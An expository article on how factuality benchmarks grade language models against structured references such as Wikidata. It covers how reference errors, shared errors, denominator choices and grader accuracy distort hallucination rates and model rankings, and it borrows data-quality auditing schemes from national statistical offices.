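# Ground truth problems when grading model factuality against structured reference databases

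## How a database becomes the standard for a model's claims

Factuality tests measure how often a language model hallucinates, or presents a false statement as fact. Checking thousands of statements by hand is slow and expensive, so many tests compare the model's claims with a reference database, a structured collection of records that a program can search. A claim is one checkable factual statement, such as a person's date of birth. The usual database is Wikidata, which volunteers edit and which held roughly 118 million entities (people, places, works, companies) in August 2025. Most earlier tests of what models know took their questions from public databases, chiefly Wikidata, according to *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025).

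The measured hallucination rate is the share of claims that the grading procedure marks as false. People want to know the true hallucination rate, which is the share of claims that are actually false. The two rates differ when the database is wrong, out of date or incomplete, or when the program compares the wrong things. The published figure doesn't show how much of it is due to the model's errors.

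Some researchers would object to calling every false claim a "hallucination". *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word for output that conflicts with the model's training data or with the text it was given. By that definition, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is out of date, not hallucinating, when it names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics. Tests that grade against a database mostly ignore this distinction and count any false claim, whatever the training data contained.

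Statistical offices faced the same difficulty long before language models existed. Statisticians often reuse administrative data, which are records that an organisation keeps to run a service, such as tax or benefit files. The UK government's guidance *Administrative data* points out that organisations generally do not collect these records solely to produce statistics. A benefits agency has to pay the right person this month, and may care little whether the occupation field is current. Survey researchers nevertheless long used such files to check what people had told interviewers about their earnings or benefits, and counted every difference as the respondent's mistake. Grading a language model against Wikidata is nearly the same procedure, and Wikidata's volunteers did not set out to build a grading standard either. Errors are harder to detect with a model because most models have probably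 trained on Wikipedia, so model and database can share a falsehood, whereas people do not learn their own income by reading the tax file.

### One question, from record to grade

A Wikidata record joins an entity, a property and a value, such as (Albert Einstein, date of birth, 14 March 1879). FactNet, an open resource published in February 2026, links 1.7 billion Wikidata statements to passages in Wikipedia, and its makers used it to test two models. Their procedure turns a record like Einstein's into the question "When was Albert Einstein born?" It then converts the model's reply to a standard format, compares it with the recorded value and grades it correct, hallucinated or refused. These steps are easy for Einstein's birthday, but any of them can fail when the entity is obscure.

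The record may be false (a reference error) or out of date. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of models from how many obscure facts they know, includes an audit of 557 questions taken from Wikidata. One record gave 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College, while Wikipedia gives 2017. Another still listed Roku in Los Gatos, which it left in 2019, and a third listed a bronze foundry as the creator of Giacometti's sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I*. After the auditors corrected five of the answers, models that had been marked wrong on those questions turned out to have been right.

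An accurate record can also yield a bad question. For example, "In what year was Putnam founded?" can't be answered without knowing which Putnam is meant. Bad questions and bad answers together can make a test unreliable. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) reports a manual check of more than 1,000 items from 16 question sets built on databases of this kind. In the two sets that researchers use most, the reviewers judged 52% of 100 sampled answers correct for WebQSP and 49.33% of 300 for CWQ, which was derived from WebQSP.

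The model may refuse, hedge or describe a different entity with the same name, and the grading program has to connect its reply to a database record. If the question was written from a record, the intended entity is already identified, but the program still has to match the value, since "NYC" and "New York City" are the same place. A linkage error occurs when the program compares a claim with another entity's record (a false link) or fails to find a record that exists (a missed link).

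Comparing the two values also takes judgement. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 expert questions drawn from published sources rather than from a database, uses four grades: correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. In one question, the model must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. A test with only "right" and "wrong" would have to grade 25 as one or the other. The grader is often another language model, and it can make mistakes. Bang and colleagues found that their grader judged correctness accurately in 95.56% of the cases they checked.

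### Questions written from records

When testers write questions from database entries, every question has an entry to check the answer against. The FactNet test, for example, used 2,000 facts, 500 each about times, relations, quantities and places, spread evenly over three tiers of languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B, both from 2024, answered without a search tool. GPT-4o was wrong on 34.1% of the questions it did not refuse, and Qwen on 38.4%. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 22.4% in the top tier, which covers ten major languages, to 44.1% in the bottom tier.

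That rise may well reflect ignorance of the less documented parts of the world. But records about those parts probably also get less attention from editors, so they may contain more errors. FactNet cannot separate the two explanations because it is designed to mirror Wikidata and Wikipedia as they stood on a given date. The breakdown of errors is open to a similar doubt, since about 34% of the supposed hallucinations were confusions between related entities with similar names, and a false link would look the same.

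Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, also published in February 2026, start from Wikidata records but ask for longer answers. Their program picks a random entity and three of its properties, and requests an overview of around 200 words. For the actor Robin Williams, the overview must cover his occupation, place of birth and children. Grading then runs in stages:

1. A small language model sorts out the abstentions, meaning replies that decline to answer.
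2. An entity-level filter compares the remaining answers with the entity's Wikipedia description, using a similarity score that weights meaning at 70% and shared words at 30%. Answers below a threshold count as being about the wrong thing.
3. A fact-level check looks for each of the three recorded facts in the answers that pass.

The team ran 25 models, the newest from August 2025, through ten rounds of 150 questions each. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best overall. It failed the entity-level filter on 8.20% of the answers it attempted, and its fact-level rate was 23.87%. The fact-level rate includes omissions as well as false claims, because the check scores a fact as incorrect when the answer leaves it out. For example, a model's rate goes up if it writes an accurate paragraph about Williams but doesn't mention his children.

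Robertson and colleagues also had people repeat the fact-level check, and the human judgements matched the original ones in 87.74% of cases. People judged only whether the answer stated the recorded fact, not whether that fact was true, so the agreement figure applies to the comparison step and not to the accuracy of Wikidata. This kind of test is also limited to facts that somebody has entered, and the researchers acknowledge that Wikidata under-represents non-English entities and marginalised topics.

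### Free text checked against records

In the other design, the model writes freely and the grader looks for records afterwards. In *KEA Explain* (2025), a language model extracts the entities in a text and the relations between them, and a linking program matches each entity to a Wikidata entry. A query then fetches Wikidata's relations between those entries, and these relations serve as the ground truth. This design is closer to how people use models, but it adds two steps that can fail, extraction and linking. It also allows claims for which the database has no entry or an empty field.

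A reference database often lacks the information needed to check a model's claim. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) reports that, of 1,000 entities from GPTKB 2.0, a database generated entirely by a language model, 36.8% were missing from Wikidata. Few of these can be inventions. In the quality check in *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), 96% of sampled entities were verifiable, so even if every unverifiable entity were among the missing ones, about a third of all the entities would be verifiable but absent from Wikidata. Human raters also found 94.5% of sampled statements true and 2.0% false.

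A grader therefore needs a rule for claims that are missing from the database, and database theory offers two. The closed-world reading treats a missing claim as false. The open-world reading allows that it may be either true or false. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of such databases, gives the example of a database that lists 500 songs by Bob Dylan, but not the anthem of Vanuatu. On the open-world reading, the answer to whether Dylan wrote the anthem has to be "don't know", however absurd the idea, unless another record names a different composer.

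*Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) uses closed-world counting. A model supplied biographical details for 1,532 philosophers born between 1800 and 1850, and a value counted as hallucinated if it matched neither Wikidata nor DBpedia, a second public database. The hallucination rate was 73.1% for dates of death and 89.6% for "influenced by". The first rate is much more trustworthy because each person has only one date of death, so a correct record rules out every other date. Nobody has a full list of the people who influenced a nineteenth-century philosopher, so the 89.6% must include true influences that no editor has entered as well as invented ones.

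*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) describes partial closed-world assumptions, which apply the closed reading to some parts of a database and the open reading to the rest. For example, a tester could treat dates of death as closed and influences as open. The tester would still have to decide whether to drop the unknown claims, count them or look them up elsewhere.

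### What the rate is a share of

Suppose a model gives c correct answers and w wrong ones, and refuses r times. Testers divide w by at least three different totals and call more than one of the results a hallucination rate. The choice of total changes the rate for two models from 2024 that Bang and colleagues tested on 5,000 short questions written from Wikipedia pages. The refusal rates and the rates among answered questions are theirs, and the other rows are calculated from those.

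| | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 83.1% | 4.1% |
| Wrong, out of all questions: w/(c+w+r) | 8.2% | 43.3% |
| Wrong, out of questions answered: w/(c+w) | 48.4% | 45.2% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly: w/(w+r) | 9.0% | 91.3% |

Depending on the denominator, the two models are about equally unreliable, or one is five times worse than the other, or ten times worse. Jackson and colleagues use the last denominator, with partially correct answers added to it, because they want to know what a model does when it lacks the answer. The choice of denominator still matters for current models. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of that test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68% of questions correctly and has a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so the model is wrong on about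 22% of all questions, or roughly 70% of those it does not get right.

A refusal makes no claim, so the hallucination rate as a share of claims is w/(c+w), where c and w are the numbers of correct and wrong claims. FactNet and Bang and colleagues both use this version. Because a model affects the denominator by choosing which questions to answer, the rate means little without the refusal rate. In the tests by Robertson and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini had the lowest entity-level rate, 7.69%, slightly below that of the larger GPT-5, but it declined 49.67% of the questions, while GPT-5 declined only 10.07%.

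### Sensitivity and specificity of grading

Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a grader works. Sensitivity is the share of false claims it marks false, and specificity is the share of true claims it passes. Calculating them requires graded claims whose truth someone has established by a more reliable method than the grader.

Robertson and colleagues come close to this with their entity-level filter. Human judges read 495 answers next to the Wikipedia descriptions and decided whether each answer was about the right entity. These are whole answers rather than single claims, and the judges' standard was Wikipedia, but the logic is the same. The published percentages are enough to recover the counts for a filter threshold of 0.700:

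| | Filter rejects | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off target, according to the judges | 192 | 98 | 290 |
| On target, according to the judges | 11 | 194 | 205 |
| Total | 203 | 292 | 495 |

Sensitivity is 192/290, or 66.2%, and specificity is 194/205, or 94.6%. The 11 good answers that the filter rejected are false alarms, which correspond more generally to true claims that a grader marks as hallucinations. Robertson and colleagues list the 94.6% as "recall" because they treat a pass as the positive result. Recall in such a paper is the share of good answers that pass, not the share of hallucinations caught.

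They also tried a stricter threshold of 0.750, and an older language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, as the judge of the same answers.

| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement with judges | Answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter at 0.700 | 66.2% | 94.6% | 78.0% | 41.0% |
| Filter at 0.750 | 83.4% | 73.2% | 79.2% | 60.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 93.1% | 45.9% | 73.5% | 77.0% |

The judges found 58.6% of the answers off target. Agreement, the figure that papers tend to quote, is nearly the same for all three graders, but the share of answers they would report as off target ranges from 41% to 77%. The stricter filter gets 103 of the 495 answers wrong, yet its total is within two points of the judges' figure because its 48 misses offset most of its 55 false alarms. If only a tenth of the answers had been off target, a filter with the same sensitivity and specificity would have rejected about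 32% of all answers.

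## How a wrong reference value changes the measured rate

A grading program can compare every claim with the database correctly and still misgrade some of them if a recorded value is false. Suppose Wikidata is wrong to give 2015 instead of 2017 as the founding year of Makran Medical College, and a tester asks three models for that year.

| Model's answer | In fact | Grade | Effect on the measured rate |
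|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | True | Hallucination | One claim too high (false alarm) |
| 2015 | False | Correct | One claim too low (shared error) |
| 2011 | False | Hallucination | None |

A shared error is a false value that appears in both the database and the model's answer. Grading against the database marks that answer correct, so the effect of a reference error on the measured rate depends on the model as well as the database.

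### The bias, step by step

Assume that the database has a value for every claim and that the program compares values without mistakes. Four shares then determine both rates:

- e is the share of claims whose reference value is false.
- h is the share of false claims where the reference is right.
- s is the share of wrong-reference items on which the model repeats the false value.
- u is the share of wrong-reference items on which the model's claim is false. It includes the repeated values, so u is never smaller than s.

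Where the reference is right, the program marks exactly the false claims, which make up (1−e)h of all claims. Where the reference is wrong, it marks every claim except those that repeat the wrong value, which adds e(1−s).

Measured rate = (1−e)h + e(1−s)

The true rate has the same first term. On the wrong-reference items, a share u of the claims is false.

True rate = (1−e)h + eu

Subtracting the true rate from the measured rate removes h altogether.

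Bias = e(1−s−u)

The bias, e(1−u) − es, is the rate of false alarms minus the rate of shared errors. If a model is truthful on every wrong-reference item, s = u = 0 and its measured rate is too high by e. If it always gives the reference's false value, s = u = 1 and its measured rate is too low by e. With e at 5%, the measured rate can be off by up to 5 percentage points in either direction. The bias is zero whenever s + u = 1, because the two kinds of misgrading are then equally common, but individual items may still be misgraded.

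*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) gives an example of such a balance from image recognition, where a label names what a picture shows. The researchers corrected the labels in a benchmark of pictures that earlier models had failed on. The accuracy of the best of 103 models rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change small enough to be chance. But 26% of the answers originally marked wrong became right, and 13% of those originally marked right became wrong. The original labels had therefore wrongly counted against the model on roughly 9% of all images and wrongly in its favor on 8%. Someone who saw only the one-point change would conclude that the labels were nearly perfect.

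### A reversed ranking

For example, two models might each make 10,000 claims, 500 of which have a false reference value (e = 5%). Model A is wrong on 4% of the claims with a correct reference, and it seldom repeats the database's errors (s = u = 10%). Model B is wrong on 6% and usually repeats them (s = u = 80%).

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims where the reference is right | 380 | 570 |
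| False alarms | 450 | 100 |
| Shared errors | 50 | 400 |
| Claims marked false | 830 (8.3%) | 670 (6.7%) |
| Claims false in fact | 430 (4.3%) | 970 (9.7%) |

Model B gets the better score although more than twice as many of its claims are false. It does worse on both the clean and the faulty records, but it gets credit for its answers on the faulty ones.

Model A's two-point lead on the clean records adds 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 points to its overall measured lead. Each percentage point by which B copies more often than A reduces that lead by 0.05 points. The measured order therefore flips when B's copying rate exceeds A's by more than 1.9/0.05 = 38 percentage points. If A's lead on the clean records were half a point, a difference of more than 9.5 percentage points would be enough.

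Sensitivity and specificity also differ between the two models, even though the database and the program are the same. The program catches 380 of A's 430 false claims (88%) but only 570 of B's 970 (59%). It passes 95.3% of A's true claims and 98.9% of B's. A tester who measures these figures on one model can't safely use them to correct the rate measured for another.

### Why models repeat a database's errors

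A copying rate as high as 80% could arise when the model and the database share a source. Suppose a web page gives the wrong founding year for a college. An editor copies the year into Wikidata, and a developer trains a model on the same page, on other pages that copied it, and perhaps on Wikidata itself. The model is then likely to repeat the false year, and its answer will match the database. The risk is probably greatest for obscure entities, where one mistaken page may be the only source for both the model and the database.

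Errors can spread from one test set to another. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong reference answers in seven benchmarks by comparing the responses of 114 models. They treated a reference answer as suspect if stronger models agreed with it less often than weaker models did. Some of the errors they found came from older datasets that the makers of newer benchmarks had reused without rechecking.

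Land and Bikel also measured how often models agreed with reference answers that appeared to be wrong, which is close to s. Six of the models were reward models, which developers use to score other models' answers during training. One of these, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the apparently wrong answers 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. The 40-point gap is about what it takes to reverse the ranking in the example above. Land and Bikel suspect either that benchmark material got into the training data or that the developers tuned the model too closely to the benchmark, but they cannot tell which.

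This is suggestive evidence, but the items were about which of several responses is better, not about dates or places. On multiple-choice questions in mathematics and science, none of the reward models showed unusual agreement with wrong answers. That is some reassurance, though a model can work out the right answer to a sum when the answer key is wrong, which it can't do for a birthday. The detection method also depends on strong models contradicting the reference, so it will miss any error they all repeat, and 38% may well be too low an estimate of ordinary copying.

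Models often make the same mistakes as one another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate pairs agreed more often, even when the models came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a legal question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Many of these mistakes must come from something the models have in common, and overlapping training text is an obvious candidate.

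In the same work, Kim and colleagues used one language model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each model used this way overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones.

The bias formula explains the pattern. If wrong answers coincide 60% of the time, then s = 0.6u, and the bias is e(1−1.6u), which changes sign at u = 62.5%. On the questions the judge gets wrong, a weak model is usually wrong too and receives credit when it gives the same wrong answer, while a strong model is often right and is penalised for it. This can also affect tests without a database. A language-model agent wrote the questions for AA-Omniscience, as Jackson and colleagues describe, and if it misread a source, another model might make the same mistake.

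Models do not always agree with the reference, however. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same option, which the answer key marked wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct, so grading against it marked nearly every model wrong for a correct answer. Comparing answers this way does not reveal errors that the models share with the key, because a question on which all 37 models give the key's false answer looks like an easy question.

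### Why the problem grows as models improve

A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the database contains just as many errors as before. Suppose that the database's error rate e stays at 5%, that no model repeats a false value from the database (s = 0), and that each model is as accurate on the items with wrong reference values as on the rest (u = h).

| True rate | Measured rate | False alarms as a share of the claims marked false |
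|---|---|---|
| 40% | 43.00% | 7% |
| 10% | 14.50% | 31% |
| 4% | 8.80% | 55% |
| 1% | 5.95% | 83% |

Reference errors have little effect on the weakest model's measured hallucination rate, but they account for most of the strongest model's rate, so most of the statements flagged as its hallucinations are true. If a developer cuts the true hallucination rate from 4% to 1%, the measured rate falls by only a third.

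A model whose measured rate is below e must be repeating some of the database's errors. Since the measured rate is at least e(1−s), the share of errors it repeats, s, is at least 1 minus the measured rate divided by e. If 5% of the reference values are false and a model's measured rate is 2%, the model must be repeating at least 60% of those false values. Once the measured rate has fallen to e(1−s), a developer can lower it further only by making the model repeat more of the database's errors.

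In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) tested models on choosing the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. Three lexicographers reviewed the items that a panel of models had flagged as suspicious, which led to 211 changed labels and 56 discarded items. On the corrected set, the best model scored 95.6%, and the top three model families were too close to separate statistically. A model that contradicts a wrong label is "penalized for being right", so when the gaps are this small, a few wrong labels can decide the ranking.

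Test makers often make the problem worse by removing easy questions to keep a test difficult. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 questions have a false reference value, and that the makers drop 600 questions because every model gets them right. If the models contradicted all 20 false values, those questions are now 20 of the remaining 400, and e rises from 2% to 5%. Any question on which every model repeated the false value would be dropped as easy. The filter therefore tends to keep the false alarms and remove the shared errors, which raises the measured rate.

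In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned up a popular set of short factual questions after selecting for difficulty in roughly this way. Of the 1,218 questions remaining at that stage, they dropped 145, or 12%, because sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous. The score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 54.0 to 56.5 with no change to the model. (The score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share correct among those attempted.) Not all 145 had false reference answers, so 12% is not an estimate of e, but it roughly indicates how much doubtful material a well-known test can contain.

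Haas and colleagues also found that models with search tools score almost perfectly on the cleaned set. The scores are this high partly because the researchers had used search-equipped models to find the conflicting sources, and so had already removed many of the questions on which such a model would disagree with the reference.

### Where the strongest models stand

On at least some tests, the best models of late 2026 have error rates low enough that a few per cent of reference errors could matter a good deal. According to Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score on AA-Omniscience v1.1, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, measured as a share of the questions it does not get right. These figures imply that Carbon answers about 59% of all questions correctly and 5% wrongly, so roughly 7% of the answers it gives are wrong, leaving aside partly correct ones. The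 same calculation for Claude Fable 5.1 gives 24%.

If 5% of the reference answers to the attempted questions were false, and neither model repeated them, those errors would account for up to 5 percentage points of each model's rate. That is about two thirds of Carbon's rate but a fifth of Fable 5.1's. The 5% is an assumption, but version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, and that kind of filter can raise the share of false reference answers.

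The newest headline figures need the same conversion before anyone can compare them with e. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest on the test. GPT-6.2 Astra still answers a larger share of questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2.

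### A simulation with imperfect labels

Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate programs that read scans. Having doctors label every scan again is expensive, so some researchers use a language model to extract the diagnosis from the written radiology report and treat that diagnosis as the truth. In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated the consequences with 10,000 artificial cases, varying the quality of the labels, the quality of the diagnostic model and the share of patients with the disease.

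In their main illustration, 30% of the patients are ill. The labels are right for 90% of the ill patients and 90% of the healthy ones. The diagnostic model is right for 80% of each, so its true sensitivity and specificity (the shares of ill and healthy patients it classifies correctly) are both 80%. In the worst case, the model's mistakes and the labels' mistakes never coincide, and the measured values are 61.8% and 74.2%. In the best case, they coincide as often as possible, and the published values are 81.6% and 95.2%.

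The best-case values appear to be miscalculated. Dividing the number of agreements by the model's 3,800 positive and 6,200 negative results gives the published values, but the paper's definition, which its worst case follows, divides by the labels' 3,400 positives and 6,600 negatives. Under that definition, the best case is 91.2% sensitivity and 89.4% specificity, which makes the range wider for sensitivity and narrower for specificity.

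The bias formula gives the same limits in terms of overall error. With only two possible answers, a model that is wrong where the label is wrong repeats the label, so u = s and the bias is e(1−2s). Since the labels are wrong for 10% of patients and the model is truly wrong for 20%, its measured error rate is 30% if it never repeats a wrong label and 10% if it always does.

Chavoshi and colleagues also ran 5,000 random trials for each setting, with the model's mistakes independent of errors in the labels. When the two are independent, s equals the model's ordinary error rate of 20%, and the measured error rate is about 26%. The trials therefore tended to make models look worse than they were. The researchers point out that real mistakes may not be independent. If a language model and a database draw on the same pages, s could be much higher, and the model could look better than it is.

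Label errors especially distort scores calculated separately for rare answers. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 patients are ill, and that the labels mark all of them as ill, along with 10% of the 9,000 healthy patients. A perfect diagnostic model then matches only 1,000 of the 1,900 positive labels, so its measured sensitivity is 53%. (The abstract attributes this figure to labels with 95% specificity, which would give 69%.) The same problem would arise in a factuality test that asks whether a given scientist has won a Nobel Prize, because wrong entries for a small share of the many non-winners could outnumber the real winners.

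### Whether rankings are safe

People who use these tests often accept that the rates are biased but trust the order of the models, since every model faces the same reference. The formula shows when that works. For models A and B graded on the same items, the measured gap equals the true gap plus

e × [(s + u for B) − (s + u for A)].

If s + u is the same for A and B, the bias cancels and the measured gap between them is correct. In the reversed ranking, the sums were 0.2 for A and 1.6 for B. This difference shifted the gap by 5% × 1.4 = 7 points, which turned a true lead of 5.4 points into a measured deficit of 1.6.

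Since s + u lies between 0 and 2, the extra term can't exceed 2e. When e is 5%, a measured gap of more than 10 points therefore can't come from reference errors alone, whatever the models do. A smaller gap is reliable only if there is some reason to think that the models copy about equally often.

The classic evidence on whether wrong labels change benchmark results is mixed. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) corrected the labels of ImageNet, a large image dataset, and the ranking of 34 image classifiers hardly changed. Only about 2.9% of the images had a clearly wrong label that could be corrected, and the classifiers varied widely in accuracy.

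On those mislabelled images alone, though, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet, which had agreed with the wrong labels most often, fell from first to 29th when graded against the corrected labels, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues then removed correctly labelled images to see how common the errors would have to be to change the overall ranking. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once mislabelled images made up 9% of the set.

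The reversal may be somewhat exaggerated. A ResNet-50 network picked out the suspect images and proposed the new labels, which probably favours similar networks. Even so, the result fits the worry about shared errors, because the classifiers that looked best agreed most with the faulty labels.

For short factual questions, the results of Haas and colleagues allow a rough check. Two neighbouring pairs among the 13 models they tested changed places between the original and the cleaned set, with DeepSeek R1 overtaking Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini overtaking Claude Sonnet 4. Better reference answers may not be the only cause, because the cleaned set favours questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and an earlier Claude model had all missed. That selection probably disadvantages later Claude models too.

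Models are often graded against different reference records. On the cleaned set, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 only 35.5%. If a model skips questions about obscure people and places, and the records about them are less reliable, then e is lower among the claims it makes. In free text, the models make different claims, so two models may have hardly any records in common. The safe gap is then the sum of the two models' values of e instead of 2e.

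Reference errors would have to be very common to explain the 17-point difference between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 in the share of wrong answers. They could more easily explain the difference in net score between Claude Opus 5.5, at 48, and Fable 5.1, at 46. A false alarm counts double in a net score because it turns a correct answer into a wrong one, so false alarms on 1% of questions would be enough to produce the two-point difference if they affected Fable 5.1 and not Opus 5.5.

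## Auditing the database before it is used

Reference errors can move the measured rate by up to e in either direction, where e is the share of claims with a false reference value. To use this limit, a tester needs at least a rough estimate of e. Statistical offices need a similar estimate whenever they take over a file that another organisation compiled. They trace how the values got into the file, identify what could have gone wrong in the process, and check a sample of records against better evidence.

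### How errors enter the original file

New Zealand's national statistical office, Statistics NZ, examines such files with a scheme that the statistician Li-Chun Zhang published in 2012. According to its *Guide to reporting on administrative data quality* (2016), the office judges a file against the purpose for which its owners collected it in phase one, and against the new purpose in phase two. An office can reuse its phase-one findings when another project wants the same file. The split also shows how a file can be good enough for one use but not for another.

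Three of the phase-one errors concern the values in the file:

- Validity error is the gap between what the owners wanted to know and what they decided to record.
- Measurement error arises when the wrong value goes into the file, as when a builder writes $20,000 on a consent form instead of $200,000. Statistics NZ also counts empty fields here.
- Processing error comes from later editing. For example, a clerk may divide a figure by ten because it looks too large, although it was right.

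The others concern which people or things are in the file at all:

- Frame error covers whatever the file could never include, such as cash sales in a shop system that records only card payments.
- Selection error covers whatever could be in the file but isn't, such as eligible voters who never registered.
- Missing/redundancy error arises when the owners wrongly delete an entry or enter it twice.

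Volunteers type in some of Wikidata's dates of birth, and automated accounts have copied many others from Wikipedia and library catalogues. Editors can cite a source for a date, but the software doesn't require one. Automatic checks flag oddities such as a birth date later than the death date, and volunteers decide whether to act on the flags. Dates are probably missing most often for people who lived before civil registration, people from poorly documented places, and living people who keep out of the public eye.

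Hardly anyone enters their own date of birth, so nearly all the dates are what statisticians call proxy responses. Statistics NZ's *Quality indicators for phase 1 errors* treats proxy responses as about as reliable as people's own answers on objective, public matters and often less reliable on private ones. A little-known sculptor's date of birth may be a private matter, unlike a president's, and so may be less reliable.

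### What reuse adds

Phase two covers the problems that arise when an office uses a file for a new purpose, often together with other files. Relevance error means the chosen measure doesn't quite fit the new question, as when a statistician uses taxable income to measure personal income. Mapping error occurs when somebody converts the old values into new categories. For example, a consent form may list "retail/office" when the statistics need one or the other. Comparability error is a conflict between files that are each correct. Someone who loses a job and claims a benefit in the same period can appear as employed in the tax data and unemployed in the benefit data.

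Coverage error includes people and things that are missing from the file and those that the office fails to link across files, perhaps because of a misspelt name. Identification error arises when the office makes mistakes in grouping records that belong together, such as two consents for successive stages of one building job. Unit error arises when the office creates its own units, such as households from a list of addresses.

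A factuality test uses Wikidata for a new purpose, and some of the resulting errors come from the tester's program. When an editor knows only the year of a birth, Wikidata stores the year and marks the date as accurate to the year. But its query service returns the date as 1 January of that year, and a program that doesn't also retrieve the precision will treat that as the actual birthday. Wikidata also keeps some values that editors have rejected, with a "deprecated" label that a program can miss if it doesn't check for it. In both cases, the record is fine and the tester should fix the program. Statistics NZ likewise says that knowing the cause of a gap in coverage is far more valuable than knowing that the gap exists.

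The table applies each error to dates of birth.

| Error | Form in Wikidata | Effect on the measured rate | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | A baptism date stands in for an unrecorded birth | Up if the model gives the true date, down if it repeats the baptism date | Read the cited sources for a sample of early entries |
| Measurement | The source is wrong or an editor mistypes the year | Up for true answers, down for repeated errors | Look for independent evidence |
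| Missing value | The field is empty | Up if the tester counts the claim as false, otherwise none | Count empty fields by period and country |
| Processing | An import swaps day and month | Up, unless the model repeats the swapped date | Compare the entries with the imported file |
| Frame or selection | The person has no entry | As for an empty field, and the test covers only documented people | Compare with an outside list of people |
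| Missing/redundancy | One person has two entries with different dates | Depends on which entry the program uses | Search for entries with matching names and death dates |
| Relevance | The test requires the exact day when only the year matters to users | Up | Grade a sample both ways |
| Mapping | The program reads a year as 1 January | Up | Count dates that fall on 1 January |
| Comparability | Wikidata and a library catalogue follow different calendars | Depends on which source the tester prefers | Count disagreements between the two |
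| Coverage | The program fails to connect a claim to the person's entry | Depends on the rule for unmatched claims | Search by hand for a sample of unmatched names |
| Identification | The tester merges two databases' entries for different people with the same name | Up for true answers | Compare occupations and places in merged entries |
| Unit | A sentence with a birth date and birthplace counts as one claim or two | Changes the total as well as the number of errors | Have two people divide the same texts into claims |

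Statistics NZ also rates each phase-one error by its risk of bias and of variance. A tester can reduce variance by adding more questions, but not bias. Statistics NZ rates validity and frame errors as high risk for bias and low risk for variance, and measurement and processing errors as high risk for both. It rates selection error as low risk for bias, but that probably doesn't hold for Wikidata, because volunteers tend to create entries for people who are already well documented.

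### Checks on the whole file

The United Nations' *Module for Quality Assurance when using Administrative and Other Data Sources* (2025), which the UN Statistical Commission endorsed that March, sets out ten requirements for offices that use data they did not collect. Some depend on the provider's cooperation, such as having an agreement with the provider and producing a joint report on data quality. The UN makes an exception for data that anyone can download, and Wikidata belongs in that group. A tester should still find out how the data were produced, consider whether they might change without notice, evaluate them before and during use, and tell readers about their limitations.

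An annex lists about two dozen quality indicators, most of which a program can calculate. They include the share of missing values, the share of duplicate entries and the average delay before an event appears in the data. The annex separates inconsistent values, which an office must correct before going further, from implausible ones, which it may leave uncorrected. A car with two different registered owners is inconsistent, while one person with more than five cars is implausible. By the same logic, a death recorded before a birth must be an error, while a living person aged 115 should be checked.

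*Cataloguing errors in administrative and alternative data sources*, published by the UK's Office for National Statistics in April 2023, pairs each type of error with ways of measuring it, including latent class models, which estimate error from several imperfect sources. It also suggests a simpler check, comparing a file with earlier versions of itself. This works well for dates of birth because they never change. If last year's copy of Wikidata gives a different date from this year's, at least one of them must be wrong, unless an editor only added a day to a known year. The share of dates that changed is an easy way to gauge how many errors the older copy contained, although most of them may have gone unnoticed.

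ONS also describes dual system estimation, which uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many people are missing. Suppose a national biographical dictionary names 1,000 people and Wikidata has entries for 800 of them. If inclusion in one list is independent of inclusion in the other, Wikidata covers about 80% of the people who belong in it. But inclusion is not independent here, because famous people tend to be in both lists and editors use such dictionaries to create entries, so the true coverage is probably lower than 80%.

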